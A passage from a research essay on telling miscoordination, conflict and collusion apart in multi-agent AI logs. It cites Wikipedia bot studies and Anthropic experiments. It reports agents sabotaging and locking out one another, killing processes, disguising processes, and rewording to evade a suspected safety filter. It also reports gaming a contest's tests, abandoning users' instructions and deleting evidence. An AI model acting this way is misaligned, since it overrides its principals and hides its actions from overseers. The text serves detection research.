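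Liu and Lin (2026) explain in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* why such a replacement is informative. While a rival's behaviour stays the same, its opponent's choices reveal only payoffs averaged over that behaviour. The average can hide how heavily a payoff depends on what the rival does, and only a change in the rival's behaviour will reveal this. They prove that other kinds of variation, such as changes in how today's actions affect tomorrow's conditions, can't make up for observing too few different rival behaviours.

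Liu and Lin warn, "Identified is not the same as measured." In principle, a script that picked L 50.1% of the time would be enough for identification. Suppose that A wants to match but is noisy, so it picks L on 69% of nights against the 70% script and on 50.1% of nights against the 50.1% script. This noise level is invented. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, about 30 nights would be enough to distinguish 69% from an even split, but distinguishing 50.1% from an even split would take about a million.

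The same problem arises in their airline data. On the routes where American Airlines and Southwest both appeared, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the quarters, so American's response to its absence was hard to see. Even the most precise estimate of the rival's effect had an interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour, and narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

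### Cooperation that somebody wanted

Now suppose that A and B never clash. Half the time A takes L and B takes R, and the other half they swap. The outcomes alone rule out matching pennies and independent coin tosses, because the agents are somehow avoiding each other, but they don't show whether anybody wanted the agents to do this.

Suppose L and R are two contracts offered each week, and each agent has time to bid for only one. If both agents work for the same company, taking turns is load balancing, which the company probably wants. If they work for rivals who are supposed to compete, it is bid rotation, a standard way for a bidding ring to divide up work. The log rows are the same in both cases. As in the proof about delegations, the contents of the log don't depend on the missing fact, here whom the agents work for, so no statistical method can recover it from them.

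Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, warn that current detection methods handle this boundary badly because its location depends on context.

An investigator will often know who owns the agents, and may know that they were supposed to compete. Outcome data can then help show whether the rivals coordinated, if the data are detailed enough. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* that honest competitors may also seem to take turns winning. A firm with a backlog of work has higher costs, so it bids higher and loses until the backlog clears.

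Their test uses only auctions where the two best bids nearly tied. Under competition, the winner of a near-tie is close to random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar backlogs. In a ring that takes turns, the narrow winner is still the firm whose turn it was. The same logic works for rings that protect the current supplier, and the researchers applied it to Ohio school-milk auctions, where prosecutors had charged some dairies with doing this. Narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be the current supplier in auctions where all the bidders were implicated. The researchers found no significant difference in auctions where none were, despite having more than ten times as much data.

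Kawai and colleagues offer the test as a screen to help authorities decide where to look, and say it can't replace direct evidence such as testimony or records of communication. The test also needs the size of every bid, including the losing ones, which the slot log doesn't have. It can distinguish coordination from competition, but it can't show whether the principals were entitled to want that coordination. Clashes don't rule out collusion either, since a cartel can go through a price war.

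### What each further kind of record adds

Each kind of record in this table can break ties that outcomes leave, but only under assumptions of its own.

| Record | What it can separate | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | regular turn-taking from independent choices | behaviour is stable over the period |
| Messages | slot sharing from matching pennies; agreed turn-taking from turn-taking without an agreement | the log covers every channel |
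| Instructions | shared goals from opposed ones; sometimes wanted from unwanted cooperation | agents follow their instructions, and the instructions are complete |
| Reasoning text | deliberate turn-taking from accident | the text reflects what drove the action |
| Replays | a split that depended on a particular message from one that would have happened anyway | the rerun reproduces the original conditions |
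| Randomised interventions | slot sharing from matching pennies | agents notice the change, and it doesn't spill over to other groups |

Messages are useful evidence partly because their value to the agents depends on the game. In slot sharing, B benefits from truthfully announcing "I'll take L", and A benefits from believing it. In matching pennies, an informative announcement would hurt B. If B were more likely to pick L after saying "L", A would pick L too and win more often than not. An analyst can therefore check whether announcements predict actions. If they do over a long period, the agents' goals are probably not wholly opposed.

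The absence of messages is weaker evidence, because Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

Instructions are the most direct evidence of whether agents share a goal, but an analyst has to consider what they imply, because two agents that are both told to "finish before the other job" have opposed goals despite the identical wording. An instruction not to contact other bidders shows what the principal wanted about collusion, or at least what it wanted on record, since a principal that wants its agent to join a bidding ring is unlikely to write that down.

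Reasoning text might show that agent A gave up a contract because it thought it was agent B's turn. But the text can also leave out reasons that affected the decision, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses to check against other records.

Replays are one way to check them. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns the rest. If the run now succeeds, the step counts as a cause of the failure. This requires a log of which steps depended on which, such as which tool call produced a result and which results a piece of reasoning used. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This suits agents that behave differently from run to run better, though the validation used synthetic cases with known causes. With the two bidders, an investigator could delete a message in which B offered to leave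 a contract to A, then rerun A many times. If A still bid for that contract just as often, the message probably made no difference to A's choice.

Replays become harder with more than one agent. CausalFlow relies on a checker that marks each run as a success or a failure, but in a conflict agent A's success may be agent B's failure, so somebody has to decide whose result counts. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of an assistant's replies but keeps the user's later messages the same. This isolates the reply's effect on the assistant, but in a real conflict B would react to the change. A realistic replay would have to run B again too, and B may belong to a company that won't allow it.

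Randomised interventions don't require simulating the other side, because the real agents react. But experimenters routinely assume that the people or firms in a trial don't influence one another, as Lewbel notes. Agents that interact violate this assumption by design. The remedy is to randomise whole groups, giving the shared signal to some pairs and not to others, and to prevent contact between pairs.

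### Measuring alignment and capability separately

Another approach is to measure directly the things that the labels depend on. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model a situation in which each principal hands its decisions to one agent. The model has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals, because an agent may not want quite what its principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

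- Individual alignment: how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability: how close an agent comes to the best response to what the others do.
- Collective alignment: how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability: how much of the benefit that self-interested play would lose the agents manage to recover.

If every agent responds perfectly to the others, collective capability is

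(w − w₀) / (w⋆ − w₀)

where w is the average payoff the agents achieve, w₀ the average in the worst equilibrium and w⋆ the highest possible average. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each car 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the coast road, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Two cars on the motorway therefore have a collective capability of 0, and two cars that take turns on the coast road have 1.

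The two slot games are at opposite ends of the collective alignment scale. Slot sharing scores 1 because the agents' payoffs are identical, and matching pennies scores 0 under the distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. Individual capability is 1 in both games, since neither agent could do better against a coin toss. In slot sharing, the coin tosses also give a collective capability of 0. Together, these values fairly describe miscoordination, because the agents have the same goal and each plays well individually, but they do badly as a group.

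The measures are less helpful with collusion. A smoothly run bidding ring would also have a collective capability close to 1, because the overcharged customer is not one of the principals in the model.

Estimating the measures takes data that deployment logs rarely contain. Sourbut and colleagues assume a sample of action combinations, each with the payoffs of both the agents and the principals. Alignment is then fairly simple to estimate, because the analyst only has to compare payoffs. Capability is much harder, because the analyst needs to know how much better or worse the agents could have done, and agents of fixed ability may never produce those outcomes. The analyst also has to see the agents acting both alone and together, and even then gets only upper bounds. In tests on randomly generated games, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate. A company might use revenue or customer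 ratings as a stand-in for its own payoff, but there is no obvious stand-in for the agent's payoff.

### Whether the label matters

For the server slots, an operator can try a fix and see if it works without first diagnosing why the agents clash. The clashes are a nuisance whatever their cause. A shared signal should end them if the agents share a goal, and it does no harm if the agents are playing matching pennies.

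Outcomes alone are not enough when the fix for one failure can cause another. Suppose L and R are contracts and the agents belong to rival firms. When both agents choose the same contract, the firms are competing for the same customer. An operator who mistook this for miscoordination might add a shared signal, which would let the firms run a bidding ring by taking turns, without exchanging messages.

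The opposite mistake is to treat load balancing as collusion. Idowu and colleagues list closing communication channels and removing access to shared memory as possible penalties for collusion, and warn that harsh penalties could discourage legitimate cooperation. If the agents were taking turns to balance load, cutting them off from each other might bring the clashes back.

The operator doesn't need certainty to choose between these risks. Let p be the probability that the turn-taking is collusion, H the harm from leaving a ring alone and C the cost of breaking up useful cooperation. Closing the channel is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if

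p > C / (C + H)

If a ring would do four times as much harm as losing load balancing, the threshold is 20%. Ownership records alone will often put p well above or below 20%, and the operator can then act without reading any messages.

Some remedies can be applied without diagnosing intent. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms and paid a penalty whenever their price was above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. But this rule would also penalise an honest seller whose costs were higher than its rivals', and the prices alone would not show whether a penalised seller was colluding or had higher costs.

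## Signs of miscoordination

Miscoordination requires a shared goal, and outcomes alone can't show that agents had one. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to share a goal mainly where one principal deploys several of them on a single job. An analyst can therefore start with those deployments, treat the shared principal as provisional evidence of a shared goal, and look for places where the agents interfered with one another.

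Six mechanisms leave patterns that a program can count:

| Mechanism | What to count | Fields the log needs | Harmless pattern that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | tasks that two agents both did | task description or tool arguments, agent, times | planned redundancy, retries |
| Lost update | writes that started from an outdated version and removed another agent's changes | file, version read, version written, agent | a deliberate return to an older version |
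| Deadlock | closed loops of agents waiting for one another | who is waiting, for whom, since when | a slow reply |
| Dropped handoff | requests without a reply, and replies that nobody used | request ID, recipient, reply, later use | a notice that needs no reply |
| Incompatible assumptions | the same quantity or term with two meanings | values with units, message text | conversion between formats |
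| Overloaded resource | requests compared with jobs accepted | requester, job ID, time, result, capacity | retries after a fault, a real rush of work |

### Duplicated and overwritten work

The easiest duplicates to find are two calls to the same tool with the same arguments. If the arguments can't be stored for privacy reasons, an operator can store a hash instead, which is a short code computed from the text. Identical calls have the same hash, but duplicates that differ in wording don't. To find those, the operator needs the task descriptions and has to judge when two tasks are the same.

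Agents often repeat work deliberately. In one experiment by Anthropic, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with instructions to review one another's findings. An agent reviewing a finding would study the same code as the agent that reported it, as might also happen if they had failed to divide the work. But planned repetition is usually followed by a step that compares the results, such as a vote or a reviewer's verdict. Here, a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was valid and new, so its "not new" rulings would give a fairly direct count of accidental duplicates. Retries are easier to exclude, because one agent repeats its own call after an error.

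In a lost update, agents A and B both read version 7 of a file. A saves its changes as version 8. B then saves its edited copy of version 7 as version 9, and A's changes disappear. Git normally stops B and reports a conflict between the two edits, so in a code repository it often makes sense to count reported conflicts.

A record of the version each write started from would also help with the `prices.py` case. If B never read A's version, it can't have been trying to undo A's work. If B read A's version and then restored its own, it overwrote A's work deliberately, although it may have mistaken A's changes for a fault.

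*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists write conflicts, reads of outdated data and competition for locks among the failures that other studies have documented in deployments of vector databases, which agents often use as memory. The list doesn't show how common these failures are.

### Waiting and dropped handoffs

Suppose a pricing agent is waiting for a finance agent's approval, while the finance agent is waiting for the final price. To find such cases, a program can draw an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. A loop of arrows is a deadlock if none of the agents will stop waiting. If a reply is just slow, the arrows lead to an agent that is still working. Many tracing systems record a span only after it ends, so the calls stuck in a deadlock may be missing from the log.

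Agents built on language models seldom wait so strictly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 experimental runs in which agents with private files worked for separate principals, whose interests were shared in some scenarios and opposed in others. Waits could time out, which prevents a permanent deadlock, but some teams still got stuck because the agents kept asking one another for information and never submitted anything. Every message in such a loop arrives and every agent looks busy, so a better warning sign is the number of messages since the task last moved forward, for example since somebody last saved a new file.

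The cooperative scenarios also produced dropped handoffs. In one scenario, a lead agent was writing a legal memorandum with three specialists. It waited four times, then filed the memorandum before receiving the assessment from the specialist who held the expert report. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1, so an analyst who reviewed only low-scoring work would have missed the problem. Early filing became more common as teams grew and the lead had more requests open at once. If the log marks which messages need a reply, a program can count the requests still open when a task ends.

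A handoff can fail even when the reply arrives. In a customer-records scenario, a coordinating agent asked a legal specialist for a decision on a discount and received one, with limits on the price guarantee and on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the decision to the agent that maintained the customer records. Counting unanswered requests would miss this failure, but searching for the decision's record number would show that it never reached the agent that needed it.

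Handoffs that no agent starts are the hardest to count. Some lead agents contacted no one and reported that documents were "not provided", although another agent in the directory had them. A program can compare the agents in the directory with those contacted, but a lead often has good reason not to contact some of them, so identifying the failure requires a record of which agent had what information. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that such an error may be imperceptible in conversation logs because the error is a missing message. Facts that agents withhold from a group decision are hard to detect for the same reason.

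### Incompatible assumptions

Agents can exchange every message on time and still misunderstand one another, like the two driving agents that pulled over to opposite sides of the road. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which one agent reports that the grid is "stable" and another, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean the problem is fully resolved. They suggest having a language model search the messages for ambiguous terms, and measuring how often the receiving agent asks for clarification. A low rate of questions is weak evidence of misunderstanding, though, since agents that understand each other also ask few.

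Mismatched units are easier to detect. If one agent records prices in dollars and another in cents, their figures for the same item always differ by a factor of 100, whereas ordinary mistakes vary in size. The mismatch is harmless if the receiving agent converts the figure before using it, so the log has to include the figure that agent acted on.

### A queue with 2.4 million requests

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

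This ratio is clear evidence of a flood, but it doesn't measure how much work the flood prevented. A program that asks 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, possibly all for the same job. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, it was fully used, and the harm was mostly wasted traffic. If it had room for 1,000 jobs and 1,000 were waiting, the flood may have kept hundreds of them from running. Anthropic doesn't report the number of separate jobs or the system's capacity, both of which are needed to tell these cases apart.

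Retries can also produce long runs of refused requests. Well-designed software waits longer after each refusal, so the gaps between its requests grow and traffic eases when the system is busy. Retries without these growing gaps aren't necessarily miscoordination either. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, contrast an agent that keeps repeating a failed call because it ignores the error message with one whose valid call fails because the external service has changed or gone down. These failures look alike to the user, and either can happen with only one agent. The error messages and the service's own records would help tell them apart.

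Whether the flooded queue counts as miscoordination depends on whose jobs were in it. If each agent cared only about its own jobs, Hammond and colleagues would class the flood as conflict, like the overfished lake. If all the jobs belonged to one principal who wanted as many as possible done, the flood would be miscoordination, even though the log would be the same. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend partly on the agents' motivations. The success of the shared signal in the two slot games also depended partly on the agents' motivations.

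### Merge rate and code sharing

Anthropic's game-building experiment illustrates how a single measure of coordination can mislead. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a code repository. The researchers compared five Claude models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference.

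To change the main version of the code, an agent opens a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only when merged. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of theirs. Newer models merged most of theirs, so by this measure alone they had largely solved the problem.

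The second measure, code sharing, changes the picture. Let s_f be the proportion of file f that a given agent wrote, so that 1 − s_f is the proportion other agents wrote. The agent's code sharing is the average of 1 − s_f over all files, weighted by s_f:

code sharing = Σ s_f(1 − s_f) / Σ s_f

An agent that wrote all of every file it worked on scores 0. One that wrote half of each of two files scores (0.25 + 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. Anthropic reports the median agent's score in each group.

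With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the median agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Proposed changes clash when they affect the same code, so agents that stay out of one another's files can merge almost everything. A high merge rate may therefore mean that the agents coordinated well, or that they left themselves little to coordinate. The two measures together separate these cases:

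| | Agents mostly keep to separate files | Agents work on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| **High merge rate** | little contact, so few clashes (Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview) | successful joint work (Sonnet 5) |
| **Low merge rate** | some other obstacle, such as poor code or a lack of reviewers | clashes (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6) |

Code sharing was low for every model, so Sonnet 5's was high only by comparison. Low sharing isn't necessarily a failure, since human programmers often give each part of a program a single owner. Neither measure reflects the quality of the joint result, and the games were poor whichever model built them. Checking whether separately written parts fit together would require another record, such as the results of tests on the whole program.

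Code sharing can also hide lost updates. If B overwrites all of A's work and an analyst computes the score from the final files, B appears as the sole author and scores 0.

### MAST and its revisions

The main classification of failures from agent traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, base it on more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks for building groups of agents. The agents were working on benchmark tasks, such as coding and mathematics problems, rather than in live deployment. Three people labelled 15 traces, and their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model labelled the full set, and the accuracy of its labels is a separate question.

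MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, which correspond only loosely to the categories of Hammond and colleagues:

| MAST group | Failure modes | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task description, disobeying the role description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | none, since a single agent can do all of these |
| Inter-agent misalignment | restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning | mostly miscoordination |
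| Task verification | stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | none directly, though poor checks let errors cascade |

Even the middle group of MAST's failure modes fits miscoordination only roughly, because a lone agent can also drift off its task or act against its own reasoning. The two modes that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3% of the labelled failures. MAST has no separate mode for lost updates, deadlock or overloaded resources. It also has none for conflict or collusion, because the agents it covers were meant to cooperate.

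MAST has larger gaps when agents have different principals. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no MAST counterpart for 7 of their 20 failure modes, including collusion and disagreement between the two sides' records. They also point out that a negotiating agent's principal may want it to withhold information.

Other researchers have extended the list or questioned whether one list is enough. *MAADBench* (2026) adds a group for the weaknesses of individual agents and another for errors that spread. Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from public bug reports and code changes on GitHub, and 63% were of types with no MAST counterpart. Many involved tools and outside services, whereas MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. The GitHub failures are closer to live use than benchmark runs are, but they include only what developers chose to report.

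*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) argues that any fixed list of failure types will miss failures specific to a system's roles and subject matter. The researchers generated separate lists from traces in six domains, and any two lists overlapped by an average of 14%. MAST, a fixed list, was still nearly as useful as a custom one in one of their tests. A coding agent solved 68% of its problems with feedback based on MAST and 70% with feedback based on a list made for that agent.

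MAST labels also appear on successful runs, so a label alone doesn't show that a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared labels on successful and failed runs and found that "incorrect verification" separated them best. For Gemini 3 Flash, this label appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.7. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, a ratio of 1.9. Analysts therefore need a separate baseline for each model.

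*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites MAST for the statement that multi-agent systems fail "in production" 41% to 87% of the time, but those rates come from benchmark runs. Researchers can tell which benchmark runs failed because the right answer is known, while live systems often give no such signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies incidents in a live agent system that went unnoticed for hours to months, with no task visibly failing and every automatic check passing. A company that searched for lost updates and open requests only after a task had failed would have missed all of these incidents.

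## Signs of conflict

Agents with different goals have a reason to undo each other's work, so an obvious way to look for conflict is to count how often they do. The best historical test of this method comes from Wikipedia, which has long used automated editors, known as bots, and keeps the history of its pages. Two research teams used that history to study whether the bots were in conflict, and reached opposite conclusions. The bots were in live use, but they were fairly simple scripts rather than agents built on language models.

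### Two readings of Wikipedia's bots

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the edits made since. The researchers found reverts by hashing the full text of the page after every edit and looking for repeated hashes. This method works in any language and doesn't require knowing what the edits were about.

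Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for humans reverting humans. Bots also edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits. The argument that bots were fighting therefore depended more on how pairs of bots behaved over time. If bot i reverted bot j r_i times, and bot j reverted bot i r_j times, then

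imbalance = |r_i − r_j| / (r_i + r_j)

reciprocity = turns / (r_i + r_j − 1)

where a turn occurs whenever the next revert comes from the other bot. Two bots that alternate for six reverts have an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 5/5 = 1. If one bot makes all six, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0. Pairs of bots were more balanced and more reciprocal than pairs of humans, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meaning bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers ran them without a formal way to coordinate.

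In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study and rejected its conclusion. Their data covered seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and contained 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them in articles. They also kept each edit's summary, a short note explaining the change. They read individual cases closely, wrote more than 60 search patterns to find similar summaries, and checked random samples of the matches. Two kinds of routine maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

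One kind was fixing redirects, which are pages that forward readers from one title to another. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan-United States relations, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. About seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the earlier text, so it counts as a revert of Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement would have been between the two editors.

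The other kind was maintaining links between language editions, and it produced the most dramatic case. Wikipedia articles used to contain their own lists of links to other languages, which bots kept up to date. After a central database, Wikidata, made the lists redundant, a bot called Addbot removed them, reverting 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. Its operator had permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that reviews each bot's proposed task, and the job finished without major objections. Addbot's edits came too late for the first study, but that study's method would have counted them as conflict.

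The teams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also found that most of the reverts came from bots that managed language links, and they thought the conflict had probably ended once Wikidata took over that job. They lacked evidence of whether the bots' owners objected to the reverts.

### What separated maintenance from fights

The median revert in an article came 62 days after the edit it undid, which is slow for a conflict. Retaliation was also rare. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page.

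This is compatible with the finding that bots were highly reciprocal, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all pages, while Geiger and Halfaker counted each pair's reverts on each page separately. Suppose bot A updates a link that bot B wrote on one page, then B updates one of A's links on another page, and so on over six pages. The pair has a reciprocity of 1, although no page contains more than one revert. Two bots that maintain the same links across an encyclopedia will often do this. Someone reading agent logs should therefore look for repeated reversals of the same file, record or setting, as well as for pairs of agents that often reverse each other.

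Even together, these two clues did not reliably indicate conflict. Geiger and Halfaker found about 30,600 reverts in articles that came within 180 days and belonged to a back-and-forth on one page, but 90% of them were routine maintenance. They based their estimate of real conflict on the other 3,007, or about 0.5% of all bot reverts in articles. Their most cautious estimate is that conflict accounts for no more than 4%.

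On English Wikipedia, about half of the reverts in known bot fights met both conditions, compared with about 5% of routine reverts, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 10. But routine reverts outnumbered those in known fights by about 70 to 1, so only about 13% of the reverts that met both conditions belonged to known fights, excluding those the researchers couldn't classify. The true ratio is probably lower than 10, because the researchers found some of the fights by looking for unusually fast or repeated reverts.

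Edit summaries and approval records settled most of the remaining cases, but a preprogrammed summary describes the bot's intended task and can be wrong about the actual edit. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and CyberBot II deleted them again. The two made 41 reverts on one page in four days, and 396 across 15 pages. CyberBot II labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources", the summary its developer had programmed.

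Repetition on one page can also be a sign of cooperation. On one English Wikipedia page, bots report suspected vandals to administrators, and other bots remove the reports once an administrator has dealt with them. Bots reverted other bots 54,946 times on that page.

Most of the fights that Geiger and Halfaker describe in detail would not be conflict under the definitions of Hammond and colleagues. The developers of CyberBot II and AnomieBOT wanted the same result. The developers of Mathbot and FrescoBot did too, yet their bots spent more than two years lengthening and shortening the same links before anyone noticed. These cases are closer to miscoordination. Mathbot was also involved in a real conflict. Its developer wanted some lists to link to certain pages, but other editors' bots kept changing those lists to follow Wikipedia's guidelines. The editors settled it after two months and 17,500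 words of debate. An analyst could learn what each side wanted by reading the debate, but not by reading the reverts.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with three agents rewriting one program avoids this problem because the researchers set the agents' goals. The program was a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

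Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the agents were still in conflict when time ran out.

All the models soon turned to sabotage, and they differed mainly in how they stopped. The Sonnet 5 result comes from *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, and the other results come from Anthropic.

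| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force and then a truce |
| Sonnet 5 | more truces than any model except Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, sometimes after one agent had used force |

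The final outcome can therefore hide much of what happened. In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces, although their logs would contain the same hostile actions as an episode that ended by force.

A log without any lockout would be some evidence against a conflict of this kind if the agents run Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. It would be weaker evidence if they run a model that nearly always reaches a truce, since they may have settled their conflict without locking anyone out.

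### How escalation would appear in a log

The hostile actions in the experiment correspond to patterns that ordinary system records can capture. Each has a routine counterpart.

| Pattern | Routine activity that resembles it | Record that helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents keep restoring their own versions of one object | adding and removing temporary settings | change approvals, edit summaries |
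| One agent keeps ending another's processes, and they keep restarting | clearing stuck or duplicate jobs | job schedule, owner of each process |
| One agent removes another's access | planned changes to accounts | the request that authorised the removal |
| Agents use administrator rights more and more | the installation stage of a project | the same job done by one agent |
| A lot of work produces little lasting change | trial and error on a hard problem | earlier versions of the files |

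A simple measure of the last pattern is

net progress = lines that differ between the first and last versions / lines changed in all edits

In the `prices.py` example, the agents made four edits of 140 lines each. If the original lines matched none of the agents' versions, only 140 lines differ at the end out of 560 edited, so net progress is 25%. After 20 such edits it would be 5%. A programmer who keeps rewriting a difficult function would also score low, but would seldom return to exactly the same text, so repeated hashes can distinguish the two cases.

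The timing and order of events are also evidence. Planned maintenance usually follows a schedule, whatever the other agents do. In an escalating conflict, each step tends to come soon after the other side's last move, and the steps become more severe. An analyst might see agents restore files, then end processes, then remove access. If an agent removes access once and nothing led up to it, it is more likely to be administration.

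Some agents in the experiment disguised their programs as ordinary system tools or as another agent's work. Names chosen by agents are therefore poor evidence of who did what. The operating system's record of which account started a process is better evidence, if the agents can't alter it.

Every episode in the experiment had conflicting instructions, so it can help estimate how often these patterns appear when agents' instructions conflict, but not how often they appear otherwise. Some conflicts don't produce these patterns. A price war consists of ordinary price changes, and the log of a matching pennies game can look like a series of coin tosses.

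### The deployment behind the experiment

Anthropic doesn't describe the real deployment that inspired the experiment. The closest public account is in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months earlier, which describes a "multiagent turf war" among Mythos 5 agents. Anthropic has not said that this case inspired the experiment.

The agents were supposed to solve mathematics problems, but a fault in the surrounding software started some of them in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared request limit. Many killed the processes of the agents they shared resources with and tried to protect their own. Some disguised their processes, started decoys or wrote scripts that automatically killed duplicates.

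This case shows that agents may attack each other's processes even when their assigned tasks are compatible, so ended processes are a weaker sign of opposed instructions than the backend experiment alone might suggest. With a separate directory for each agent, all the problems could presumably have been solved. As with the flooded job queue, whether this was miscoordination or conflict depends on whether each agent's goal was to solve all the problems or only its own.

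Some agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their thoughts and ending their processes over certain keywords, so they decided to use different words. An investigator who read only one agent's trace might have gone looking for a faulty filter. The real cause would be in the other agents' process records.

Anthropic found the case through automatic monitoring of most of its internal traffic, which includes both ordinary work and evaluations. It doesn't specify which of these the case came from, so it may not count as live deployment. Anthropic reports that agents killed each other's processes in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). That figure is a poor measure of how often agents sharing a workspace come into conflict, because the total also includes completions from agents working alone.

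### Conflicts that leave a quiet log

All these patterns depend on agents acting against each other, so an agent that gives up leaves very little evidence of conflict. In an episode that ended in passivity, the log could show one agent completing its migration while the other two did nothing. The log would look much the same if the other two had crashed or had finished a different job.

An agent may also hold back from the start because it expects retaliation. In the experiment, one Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other agents' access and noted that this could harm "real colleagues". If an agent has such thoughts but decides not to act, the only evidence is in its reasoning text, which many deployments don't store. Without that text, an analyst can look for tasks that an agent received but never worked on and try to find out why.

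On Wikipedia, too, editors can have intense disputes about which bots should exist without any bot reverting another, as Geiger and Halfaker note. If the Bot Approvals Group turns down a proposed bot, the dispute appears on the discussion pages but not in the edit history.

Truces are harder to spot because the agents may be busy and polite. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. The conflict then moved from the server to the negotiation over how to choose a winner. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". It won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript stopped following their users' instructions.

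A log of such an episode might contain a successful test, a signed-off decision and no error messages, even though two of the three instructions had failed and the agents had chosen which ones without asking the people who gave them. In many other truces, the agents asked a human to step in, as most users would probably want. The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes both kinds of truce, so it doesn't measure how often the agents left the decision to a person.

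Agents can also remove evidence of a conflict when they reach a truce. In many episodes, they deleted their hostile code and apologised in notes or commit messages. An investigator who sees only the final state of the server will not find that code. Any apologies that survive are useful evidence, because routine maintenance seldom produces them.

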